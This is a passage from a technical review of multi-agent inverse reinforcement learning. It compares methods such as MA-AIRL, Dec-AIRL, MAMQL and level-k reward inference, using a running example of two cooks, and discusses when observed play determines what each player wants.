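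In large problems even these probabilities are too hard to compute directly, so their algorithm, MA-AIRL, trains neural networks against each other. Each agent $i$ has a policy $q_i$, which generates behaviour, and a function $f_i$, from which the algorithm derives the reward. A *discriminator* combines the two to estimate the probability that an action came from the experts:

$$D_i(s,a)=\frac{\exp f_i(s,a)}{\exp f_i(s,a)+q_i(a_i\mid s)} .$$

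In each training iteration, the algorithm runs the current policies to collect behaviour, adjusts each $f_i$ so that the discriminator better distinguishes this behaviour from the demonstrations, and then improves each policy using $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$ as its reward. This reward equals $f_i-\log q_i$, so a policy receives a higher reward for actions that the experts take more often than it does.

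Suppose an expert makes a one-step choice, fetching a pot 73% of the time and a salad bowl 27% of the time, while the policy starts at 50% for each. The best discriminator has $\exp f$ equal to the expert's probabilities, so when it sees a pot fetched, it outputs a probability of 0.73/(0.73 + 0.50), or 59%, that the expert did it. The policy then gets a reward of about 0.38 for the pot and −0.62 for the bowl, which pushes it towards the expert's 73%. Once it gets there, the discriminator outputs 50% for both actions, but the reward can still be read from $f$. Its values for pot and bowl differ by $\log(0.73/0.27)\approx 1$, which is the difference in their rewards for an expert with β = 1. An earlier method, MA-GAIL, also trains policies against a discriminator, but without this structure. When its policies match the experts, its discriminator outputs 50% everywhere and can't be used to recover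 a reward.

In a longer task $f$ mixes the reward for an action with the value of the situation to which the action leads. MA-AIRL therefore splits it into two parts,

$$f_i=g_i(s,a)+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s),$$

and returns $g_i$ as the reward. The $h$ terms largely cancel along a path, so they can absorb differences in value between situations without changing which behaviour is best. The practical algorithm departs from its derivation in one respect. In the derivation, each agent's choice depends on the current actions of the others, whereas the policies $q_i$ see only the state.

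Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL in simple simulated worlds, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each from trained agents. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The experts' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for MA-GAIL and −391.3 for random behaviour. In a communication task, all the differences between experts and learners were far smaller than the variation between training runs. The correlation between true and learned rewards is more relevant to reward inference. In a competitive task, where one agent tried to reach a target and the other tried to keep the first away, this correlation averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. So MA-AIRL recovered much of the reward, though its demonstrations came from simulated experts that had all trained on the true rewards.

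### Learning to replace one member of a human team

MA-AIRL assumes that every agent can observe the complete state, which people and robots rarely can. In *Dec-AIRL*, Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023) studied two workers who sort onions on either side of a conveyor belt. Each worker can see the blemishes on their own onion but may not see those on the other's. A robot that wrongly assumes its partner's onion is bad will expect the partner to throw it in the bin, and may reach for the belt just as the partner puts the onion back.

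Dec-AIRL assumes that the team maximises a common reward, but it gives each agent a separate policy that depends only on what that agent can observe. During training, one network estimates values from the full state, and a discriminator supplies the common reward by comparing the agents' joint behaviour with the demonstrations. After training, the robot takes over the policy of the worker it is replacing.

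The researchers first used a simulation in which a robot arm feeds a patient who moves towards the spoon. They added a small error to the patient's state, as real sensors would. Dec-AIRL needed 35 steps on average, compared with 131 for MA-AIRL and 24.5 for the expert pair. It caused 7 unwanted contacts per episode, compared with 12 for MA-AIRL. The test favours a policy built for partial information, and MA-AIRL ran with its default settings.

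For the onion task, they recorded four pairs of people each sorting ten batches of ten onions, which gave about 25,000 joint observations of states and actions. Across 2,304 sorting states, the best Dec-AIRL policy led to 27 conflicts over the belt and the best MA-AIRL policy to 96. They then ran the learned policies on a physical robot arm for five sessions with members of their laboratory. Pairs with a Dec-AIRL robot found 75% of the blemished onions, compared with 60% for pairs with an MA-AIRL robot and 100% for two people. The difference between the two robots was about one onion per session. The human sorters also followed a fixed routine, so the trial shows that a robot can use what it learned from a team when working next to a person, but not how it would cope with someone who adapts to it.

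### Methods from 2025

Adversarial training is slow and can be unstable, because the reward and the policies keep changing in response to each other. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) avoids adversarial training with an algorithm called MAMQL. Each agent has a marginalized critic $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$, which averages over the others' actions. The agent's policy is a soft response to this critic, so the algorithm needs no separate policy network. MAMQL adjusts the critic with a loss from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method. The loss favours critics that assign high rewards to the demonstrated actions and low values to the states that the policy visits. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the critic gives the reward for an action, averaged over the other agents.

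A final step fits a reward for joint actions, $R_i$, to these averages:

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

In the soup game, $R_i$ has four entries, one for each pair of ingredients, but there are only two averages to match, so again many joint rewards fit equally well. A regularisation term affects which one the algorithm returns.

The researchers compared the learned policies in three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for a reward of 1 or meet on purple gems for a reward of 6. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver onion soup. In the intersection task, four cars each earn 2 for arriving and lose 4 for a collision. Joint IQ-Learn is a version of IQ-Learn whose critics take all agents' actions as input.

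| Method | Gems (return per agent) | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| Joint IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL almost matched the experts in two tasks but earned little more than half their return in Overcooked, the task most like a shared kitchen. It also learned faster than the baselines, converging in Overcooked after about 4,000 episodes, compared with 31,000 for joint IQ-Learn and 100,000 for MA-AIRL. The paper reports that MAMQL's errors in the recovered rewards were 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. MA-AIRL did worse than behavioural cloning in Gems and at the intersection, which suggests that its success with simple moving agents in its original tests doesn't carry over easily, although MAMQL's developers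 ran this comparison. All the experts were again simulated, and the paper acknowledges that people may have biases that a soft response can't capture.

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, returned to exact Nash equilibria and asked how much computation they require. They set up a contest between a "stabilizer", which chooses the reward parameters θ, and a "destabilizer", which looks for profitable changes of policy. If $\pi^\dagger$ is the observed set of policies and $u_i$ is player $i$'s return, the problem is

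$$\min_\theta\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i\Big[u_i(\pi_i,\pi^\dagger_{-i};\theta)-u_i(\pi^\dagger;\theta)\Big].$$

The sum is zero exactly when no player can gain by changing alone. For the two cooks who fetch onions 75% of the time, suppose the first guess is that both soups are worth 1. Each cook then earns 0.625 per round but could earn 0.75 by always fetching onions, so the total gain available is 0.25. If the destabilizer always finds the best change, the stabilizer lowers the value of onion soup to 0.4 and raises that of tomato soup to 1.2 in small steps. At these values neither cook can gain by changing alone, and the inferred rewards have the right ratio but the wrong scale.

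Inferring rewards from an equilibrium is easier than finding an equilibrium from known rewards. With soups worth 1 and 3, the game has three Nash equilibria: both cooks always fetch onions, both always fetch tomatoes, or both fetch onions 75% of the time. The rewards that fit the third equilibrium form a single straight line, and gradient methods can find such a set without getting stuck. Goktas and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the computation grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. For one-move games, the number of steps grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where ε is the gain from deviating that the observer will tolerate. For Markov games, the bound grows with $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving ε multiplies it by about a thousand. Their comparison with nine earlier works, published between 2010 and 2021, lists no other method for Markov games with a polynomial guarantee.

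The guarantee holds only if the observer has the equilibrium policies themselves. If the observer has only a sample of play, the algorithm must find policies as well as rewards, and Goktas and colleagues guarantee only that it reaches a point where small changes no longer help. Their method also uses a simulator that returns gradients, which is rarely available for settings such as kitchens.

They ran it on 500 synthetic games of each of several economic types. In one type of market, where buyers had linear utilities, it recovered the buyers' budgets in every game when only the budgets were unknown. When it also had to infer what the buyers valued, it recovered the true parameters in only 12% of games, even though buyers could gain almost nothing on average by deviating under the inferred parameters. They also fitted a market model to hourly electricity prices in Spain, where its squared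 prediction error was half that of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. One of the three test years, 2018, is also in the final training period as the paper states it. Good price forecasts also don't show that the inferred preferences were right.

### Where the equilibrium assumption fails

The linear markets show that many rewards can fit one equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi approach this problem by describing the whole set of feasible rewards. The reverse problem, that one reward can have many equilibria, is just as serious for a machine that has to join in. Even if the machine learns that the soups are worth 1 and 3, there are still three Nash equilibria. A cook who is used to fetching onions will keep fetching them, and a machine that brings tomatoes because they make the better soup will get nothing. The machine needs a record of what this cook does as well as the reward.

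Teams can also follow different conventions. If half of the recorded pairs always fetch onions and the other half always fetch tomatoes, an observer who pools the records and fits independent policies will find that each cook fetches onions half the time. Assuming Nash equilibrium, the observer will then infer that onion and tomato soup are equally good, whatever the cooks really prefer. Analysing each pair separately avoids this error but leaves less data for each analysis.

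Computation becomes a problem again when the machine has to act. Checking a recorded equilibrium may take little computation, as Goktas and colleagues show, but in a new kitchen the machine has no record to check. It has to work out what the players would do, and finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard in general. Methods that learn policies along with rewards avoid this computation only until the task changes.

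Equilibrium models also commonly assume that the players know each other's rewards. This is less demanding than it sounds for people who have long worked together, because a cook can learn to respond well to her partner's habits without knowing the reasons for them. Yu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that many simple adaptive strategies converge to correlated equilibria. New partners haven't had time to adapt this way. A machine that is still learning whether the person wants soup or salad can't be playing its equilibrium part, and the person may well be responding to the machine's uncertainty. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption by having agents reason about each other's goals.

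An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, use the period before players settle down as evidence. They model agents that keep a score for each action. After every round, an agent works out what each action would have earned against the others' actual choices, updates its scores, and chooses higher-scoring actions with higher probability. The observer then looks for the payoff rule that makes the whole sequence of actions most probable. An and Du want to recover incentives that a platform or a toll system imposes, rather than private tastes, but the same reasoning applies to the cooks. While one cook gradually switches from onions to tomatoes, the other responds to a series of different policies, and each policy puts a different constraint on the values of the soups, whereas a settled pair provides only one constraint. To use this evidence, the observer needs a model of how the players learn, and so far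 An and Du have tested theirs on simulated learners.

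## What if people do not reason their way to an equilibrium?

Two cooks who have just met don't know each other's habits, so each has to respond to a guess about the other. These guesses may be wrong, whereas an equilibrium requires them to be correct. People often don't play a Nash equilibrium even in simple games with known payoffs, and *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* reports a proposal that they model one another only to a limited depth. Level-k models describe that depth as a number of reasoning steps.

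### Level-k reasoning

A level-0 player ignores what the others will do and chooses at random or by a fixed rule. A level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. In the "quantal" version, each of these responses is soft.

In the soup game with two people, soups worth 1 and 3, and β = 1, a level-1 cook fetches onions 27% of the time if level-0 cooks pick at random, just like the human whose machine picked at random. A level-2 cook expects that 27% and fetches onions 13% of the time, and a level-3 cook does so 8% of the time. The frequencies approach the 6% of the quantal response equilibrium. At low levels, they depend heavily on what level-0 cooks do. If level-0 cooks always fetch onions out of habit, a level-1 cook fetches onions 73% of the time and a level-2 cook 48%.

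An observer can easily mistake depth of reasoning for a preference. Suppose the observer knows that onion soup is worth 1 and that level-0 cooks pick at random. The observer then sees a cook fetch onions 27% of the time. Tomato soup is worth 3 to her if she is a level-1 cook, but only about 2.1 if she is a level-2 cook. A level-2 cook expects her partner to favour tomatoes, so a weaker preference is enough to make her choose them just as often.

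Sometimes a partner's actions do not reveal its level. In the kitchen with two jobs, if a level-0 cook always chops, a level-1 cook will stir and a level-2 cook will chop, like the level-0 cook. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example in which players propose bundles of goods, and concludes that actions reveal a player's level only if different levels lead to different actions.

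In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. *General Social Agents* (2025) cites a 2004 analysis by Camerer and colleagues in which an average level of 1.5 often predicted choices accurately across many games and groups of people. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with that average, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A new partner may therefore reason far less deeply than an equilibrium requires.

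### Inferring depth and reward from driving data

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, estimate rewards and reasoning levels together. Their algorithm starts from a guess at the reward weights and computes each driver's policy at every level, from level 0 upwards. A level-0 driver maximises immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects. The algorithm then goes through each recorded encounter and updates the probability of each level $k$ after every action:

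$$P(k\mid \xi_t)\;\propto\;\pi^{k}(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(k\mid \xi_{t-1}),$$

where $\xi_t$ is the recording up to time $t$. Next it adjusts the reward weights to make the recordings more probable, counting each level according to its current probability, and repeats the whole process. The weights stay the same across recordings while the levels can differ, which gives the algorithm some chance of telling them apart.

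Tian and colleagues first tried this on simulated Pac-Man players and simulated drivers, all of whom reasoned in levels. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones, as expected when the model is correct. The more informative test used real traffic where one car had to merge into an occupied lane. They learned the weights from 30 merges and tried to reproduce another 15. One baseline assumed that every driver reasons one step deep. The other cast one driver as leader and one as follower, and had each respond to the other's actual path.

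| Method | Average distance from the real paths | Decisions to yield or not that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| One step for everyone | 17.38 | 73% |
| Leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

In one complex merge, the one-step model produced a deadlock in which both drivers tried to yield, and the leader–follower model made the wrong driver give way. The method with inferred levels reproduced the merge.

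There were 15 test merges, so the lead of 20 percentage points over the one-step model is equivalent to the decisions in about three merges. Each method also used its own model of interaction to reproduce the merges, so the better match may come more from that model than from better rewards. Neither baseline assumed an equilibrium, so the study supports letting reasoning depth vary but does not show how an equilibrium method would have done. Nobody knows what these drivers really wanted, but the learned rewards are at least plausible. In them, the driver with right of way cares mostly about progress and comfort, while the merging driver also gives weight to safety.

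*Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought* applied the same idea to 195 pairs of people who exchanged money over several rounds. The researchers used the amounts to infer how much each person minded unequal splits and how deeply that person modelled the partner.

### Teammates who are still working each other out

The level-k model fixes what each player believes about the other, but real teammates revise their beliefs as they watch each other work. Wu and colleagues built this revision into their method, MIRL-ToM. ToM stands for "theory of mind", the ability to model another agent's goals and beliefs.

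The method begins with a list of reward profiles that a teammate might have, such as "cares only about the task" or "cares only about helping". In its first phase, it reconstructs what each team member could have believed about the other at every step. After a teammate takes action $a$, the belief $b$ in profile $m$ changes by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(m)\;\propto\;P(a\mid m)\,b(m).$$

The second phase runs maximum entropy IRL for each agent separately. To predict how the agent would behave under the current weights, the learner simulates the teammate using the agent's belief at that moment. The agent's induced environment therefore changes with its belief during the task. The learner never has to solve for an equilibrium, and it can process the team members in parallel.

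Wu and colleagues tested MIRL-ToM on a simulated search-and-rescue team. A Medic and an Explorer search a grid for victims, and both must stand in the same place and act together to evacuate anyone. The Medic can also triage victims, wait and call for help. The data consisted of 16 trajectories of 25 steps. In the main test, the two simulated agents knew each other's rewards, but the learner did not know this. Wu and colleagues compared four assumptions about what each agent believed of its teammate:

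- the teammate has its true reward
- the teammate has the opposite of its true reward
- a changing belief over the true reward, its opposite and random behaviour
- a changing belief over random behaviour, a task-only reward and a help-only reward

Under the second assumption, the weights never converged. An agent that expects its teammate to work against the rescue plans behaviour that can't match the recorded evacuations, so each correction shifts the weights again. Under the other assumptions, the weights settled within about 15 rounds of training. In the third case, the list of profiles also included the opposite reward, but the recorded behaviour soon made it improbable. Failure to converge is at least visible, whereas in the soup game a wrong model of the partner gave a definite but false answer.

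The weights that did converge were often far from the true ones. These are the Medic's:

| Feature | True weight | Teammate's reward known | Belief including the true reward | Belief without the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Triage | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Search | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Distance to a found victim | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
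| Call for help | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The true Medic values evacuation 21 times as much as waiting, while the inferred Medics value the two about equally. The error is just as large when the learner knows the teammate's reward, so the model of the teammate can't be the main cause. A Medic has to wait for the Explorer before each evacuation, so 16 similar trajectories give the learner little evidence of which one the Medic wanted.

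Yet the inferred rewards produced behaviour similar to the demonstrations. With the profiles that left out the true reward, the Medic's total difference in feature counts from the demonstrations was 4.50. By comparison, two samples of behaviour from the true reward differed by 2.38 through chance, and the opposite reward gave a difference of 30.55. For the Explorer, when the belief included the true reward, the learner gave evacuation the lowest of the three weights, although its true weight was the highest. The behaviour still matched the demonstrations as closely as a second sample from the true reward would have. A machine using these weights could replace the Explorer in the same building, but it might make serious mistakes in a building where it could answer calls without evacuating anyone.

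In a further test, the demonstrators started out uncertain about each other and learned during the task. MIRL-ToM again recovered similar behaviour, with differences of 2.55 for the Medic and 2.63 for the Explorer. Wu and colleagues used no human data because they needed to know the true rewards to check the results. With a real team, researchers would also have to decide which profiles belong on the list.

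In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) treat each agent's estimate of the other's objective as another unknown to fit, without using the list. Their "level 2" refers to beliefs about objectives, not to level-2 players. In their driving example, two cars block each other because each driver misjudges which lane the other is heading for. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's objectives will conclude that both want to stay where they are.

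The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Suppose both cooks value onion soup at 1 and tomato soup at 3, but each wrongly believes that the other always fetches onions. With β = 1, both fetch onions 73% of the time. An observer who knows that onion soup is worth 1 and assumes that the cooks' expectations are correct will infer a value of −1 for tomato soup. Khan and colleagues prove, for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, that the prediction error from assuming shared knowledge has a lower bound that depends on how much the agents' beliefs differ. Their own method has to solve a harder search problem and may settle on a solution that is only locally best. It also can't recover beliefs that don't affect an agent's behaviour. Their experiments are simulated too.

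### A belief in place of an equilibrium

The methods so far differ mainly in what they assume an agent expects the others to do. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, make that expectation a separate component, which they call a predictive belief. The model describes a quantal response equilibrium if this belief equals the others' actual policies, and quantal level-k reasoning if it equals the policies of players one level down. The rest of the method is the same in both cases.

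The reward depends on the state that the agents reach, and is a weighted sum of learned features $\Phi$. For each of its own actions, agent $i$ has an expected discounted total of these features, $\bar\Psi_i$, averaged over its belief about what the others will do:

$$r_i(s')=\Phi(s')^\top w_i,\qquad \bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\bar\Psi_i(s,a_i)^\top w_i .$$

Suppose a cook believes that her partner fetches onions 90% of the time. She then expects 0.9 onion soups if she fetches onions and 0.1 tomato soups if she fetches tomatoes. With her weights of 1 for onion soup and 3 for tomato soup, these are worth 0.9 and 0.3 to her, the same values as before. Her belief about her partner affects the expected number of soups but not the weights, which describe only what she wants.

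The method trains the values to make each recorded action more likely than the alternatives, and trains $\bar\Psi_i$ at each moment to equal the features of the next state plus the discounted $\bar\Psi_i$ at the next moment. Recorded play provides the samples for both objectives, so the method needs no simulator and can handle continuous movements.

In practice, however, Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent's beliefs match how the others behaved in the recordings. This makes the beliefs correct on average, as an equilibrium method would also assume. The experiments therefore don't test the method on people who misjudge each other, and Zhang and colleagues leave inferring beliefs and rewards jointly for future work.

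They compared MA-UITD with two of the equilibrium-based methods, MAMQL and MA-AIRL, on three simulated tasks with discrete actions. Two agents cover two landmarks in Simple Spread, and an adversary keeps a "good" agent from a target in Simple Push. The third task is a version of Gems from MAMQL's own tests. The table gives average returns, and the brackets show the correlation between true and inferred rewards.

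| Method | Simple Spread | Simple Push, good agent | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −21.59 | −7.23 | 3.58 |
| MA-UITD | −21.85 (0.94) | −7.32 (0.85) | 2.95 (0.71) |
| MAMQL | −28.10 (−0.14) | −7.44 (0.00) | 2.59 (0.14) |
| MA-AIRL | −22.14 (0.64) | −7.89 (0.58) | 0.52 (0.23) |

In Simple Push, MAMQL's good agent performs almost as well as the expert, although its inferred reward is unrelated to the true one. As with the Explorer, successful imitation is weak evidence that a method has recovered the reward. MA-UITD recovered rewards best in all three tasks, but its developers ran the comparison, just as MAMQL's developers ran the one that MAMQL won. With continuous actions, the correlation between MA-UITD's inferred rewards and the true ones ranged from 0.34 for the adversary in Simple Push to 0.83 in Simple Spread. In Gems, its agents earned 3.98 and the experts earned 3.34, so the agents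 can't have been imitating the experts exactly.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to five pairs of mice that received a reward only when both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse had come to lead and the other to follow. The leaders' inferred rewards depended mainly on their own location, and the followers' on being close to their partner. Leaders and followers differed significantly in how much they valued closeness (P = 0.026). However, the researchers modelled the reward as a sum of separate terms for each mouse's position and the distance between them. No such sum fully captures the rule that both mice must be in the same zone, so the value followers placed on closeness may partly reflect the payoff from following, rather than a liking for closeness itself.

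### Can behaviour separate reward from irrationality?

Each of these methods specifies in advance most of the process by which a person turns a reward into actions, and leaves only a few quantities open, such as the level or the belief. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without specifying that process. They call the process the *planner* $p$, a function that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy. The observer sees only the person's policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

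A cook who always fetches onions may be competent and like onion soup, may dislike it and reliably choose whatever serves her worst, or may be following a habit and want nothing in particular. If we assume nothing about her planner, the process that turns her reward into actions, then any reward can be made to fit her behaviour. Watching her in other kitchens doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward that fits her behaviour would make it lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

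Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not lead us to the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must also produce the cook's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that only lists what she does. The habit story adds almost nothing to that list, so it is among the simplest explanations. The perverse cook is about as simple as the competent one, since her story only reverses two signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account would probably be longer than the habit story, because it has to include details such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

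They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are plausible, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. The methods above make such assumptions too. For example, a soft response with positive β rules out the perverse cook. The objection therefore limits what a good fit can prove, but doesn't show that the methods fail. The driving model could reproduce every merge perfectly and still be wrong about both the drivers' levels and their rewards.

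The observer loses much less when it knows the form of the irrationality but not the amount. In the soup game, an observer that doesn't know β can still learn how many times better one soup is than the other. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves a similar result for soft equilibria in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Under suitable conditions, the observer can recover the relative weights, which are often enough to choose an action.

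*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that irrational behaviour can even reveal more about a person's objectives than rational behaviour, if the observer models it correctly. A perfectly rational cook whose partner picks at random will always fetch tomatoes, whether tomato soup is worth slightly more than onion soup or three times as much. If her response is instead soft and the observer knows β, the observer can infer the difference from how often she fetches each ingredient.

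They simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the learner the correct model of each. On small random decision problems, every type of bias except one based on loss aversion had some setting that told the learner more about the person's reward than full rationality did. They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner found out almost nothing about which one she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, and seeing her behaviour removed half of the learner's uncertainty.

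The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people as merely noisy, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. This matters for shared tasks because a cook who misjudges her partner in effect plans with the wrong transition probabilities, much like the simulated people who were optimistic or overestimated their control.

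Chan and colleagues give their learner the model that it could not infer from behaviour, so their results don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. They used simulated people for a related reason. An experimenter can't check an inferred reward against a real person's without some other way of knowing what that person wants.

If researchers accept that people want the money on offer, they can measure how deeply people reason in a game with known payoffs, then assume the same depth in tasks where the reward is unknown. This works only if depth carries over from one task to another. *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes two three-player games for which level-k reasoning predicts identical choices, but people's choices differed significantly between them. An observer who relied on a level measured in one of these games could mistake that difference for a change in what the players wanted.

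## When does observed play determine what each player wants?

An observer with the wrong model of how people reason can infer the wrong reward with great confidence, and the right model doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Even if an observer knows exactly how two cooks turn their rewards into actions and has recorded them cooking together for years, several reward functions may explain every recorded action equally well. In that case, more recordings of the same kind won't narrow them down.

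There are three main reasons why observed play may not determine what each player wants. Some changes to a reward don't affect behaviour. A game may have several equilibria, and the recordings show only one of them. And people may act for each other's sake as well as their own, so a cook who keeps the counter clear may like it that way or may be doing it for her partner.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

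Adding a constant to a reward never changes what an agent does. *Potential-based shaping* is a much larger family of changes with the same property. Choose any number φ(s) for each state, called its potential. Then add to each reward the discounted potential that the agent can expect in the next state, minus the potential of the current one:

$$r'(s,b)=r(s,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(s')\mid s,b\big]-\varphi(s).$$

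Over a whole task these additions cancel on average, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change.

Suppose a cook can put a pot on the hob, and the machine then turns on the heat half the time. A hot pot has a potential of 10, everything else has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to the reward for putting the pot on the hob, and takes 10 in total from the rewards that follow if the pot gets hot. After discounting and averaging, that loss is also 4.5. The cook therefore behaves exactly as before, and an observer can't tell whether she has the original reward or the shaped one.

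Now suppose the machine starts turning on the heat every time. Under the shaped reward, the bonus is still 4.5, but the expected loss doubles to 9. An observer that has settled on this reward undervalues putting the pot on the hob by 4.5, and may wrongly predict that the cook will stop doing it. So an ambiguity that was harmless under one machine policy can cause errors under another.

The error arises because the observer assumed that the reward depends only on the state and the cook's own action. If the reward can also depend on the machine's action, the bonus can be 9 when the machine turns on the heat and 0 when it doesn't. The shaped reward then stays equivalent to the true one whatever policy the machine follows.

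Freihaut and Ramponi show how much remains open when the cook plays a soft response. Let $r_1$ and $P_1$ be the averages over the machine's policy that define her induced environment, and let $\pi_2$ be her own policy. An average reward $r_1$ explains her behaviour exactly when there is a function $V$ such that

$$r_1(s,b)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_2(b\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,b)\,V(s').$$

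$V(s)$ is the value of each state to the cook, and the observer may choose any $V$. Each choice gives another reward that fits the observed play, and any two of these rewards differ by a shaping term. The same ambiguity arises when an agent acts alone. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a noisy policy in a single environment only partially identifies the reward. With a partner, the formula also doesn't determine which joint reward $r(s,a,b)$ averages to $r_1$.

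Observed play does not always reveal how much the cook cares about the machine's own actions. Say the machine can run a noisy extractor fan, which lowers her payoff by 5 whenever it is on. If she chooses between pot and bowl at the same moment as the machine acts, she can't affect whether the fan is on, so her dislike of it has no effect on her choice under any machine policy. In a longer task she might reveal the dislike, for instance by cooking dishes that don't need the fan. Similarly, An and Du prove that data from players who are still learning can identify payoff differences but not the payoffs themselves.

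### What one equilibrium shows

Freihaut and Ramponi also describe the feasible reward set for players in a Nash equilibrium. It contains every reward function under which no player could have gained by changing only their own policy. The observed policies therefore constrain only what a player would have got if that player alone had acted differently.

They illustrate this with a stag hunt. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. Here they get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently, which makes it the two-cook soup game with stag in place of tomatoes. Suppose the observer only ever sees both hunting stag. It can infer that stag is at least as good as hare while the other hunts stag. It learns nothing about what either hunter would get if the other hunted hare. Both of Freihaut and Ramponi's alternative rewards fit the observations as well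 as the true one does:

| What a hunter gets when | True reward | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| she hunts stag and the other hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| she hunts hare and the other stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

Under alternative A, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. Alternative B creates new equilibria in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare. A machine that planned with B could switch to hare while its partner hunted stag, expecting to lose nothing, but it would get 0 instead of 3.

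A single agent's optimal policies all earn the same return, but different equilibria of a game can give the players very different returns. Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition, which admits only rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the original game. This would exclude both alternatives, because both players hunting hare is an equilibrium of the true game but not of either alternative. But the definition is hard to use, because an observer who doesn't know the rewards can't compute the original game's equilibria.

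So far the observer has known the players' exact policies. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) asked how much recorded play is needed to estimate the whole feasible set in a two-player game with one move. They found that for exact Nash equilibria no amount is always enough. Suppose one hunter always hunts stag and another hunts hare with probability 0.01% in each round, while the partner of each always hunts stag. Stag must be at least as good as hare for the first hunter, but exactly as good for the second, since a player in a Nash equilibrium never takes an inferior action. The feasible sets are far apart, yet the recordings will probably look identical for thousands of rounds. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rare action, the observer needs about 300 rounds if its probability is 1% and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%.

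The problem becomes learnable if the players take every action they use with at least some probability $\pi_{\min}$. For players with $n$ actions each, the number of rounds required in the worst case is then at least of the order of

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The permitted error ε is the greatest distance from any payoffs in one set, true or estimated, to the nearest payoffs in the other. The fraction on the left is the cost of finding out which actions the players use at all, and the one on the right is the cost of measuring how often they use them. Halving the error multiplies the measuring cost by four. Barbara and colleagues also give methods that achieve the best possible rates.

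When players may have very rare actions, the observer can instead look for all payoffs under which nobody could gain more than a small amount α by deviating. This larger set also contains the true payoffs, and the observer can learn it from finite data. But it needs more data as α shrinks, and Barbara and colleagues show that this dependence is unavoidable.

### What soft responses add

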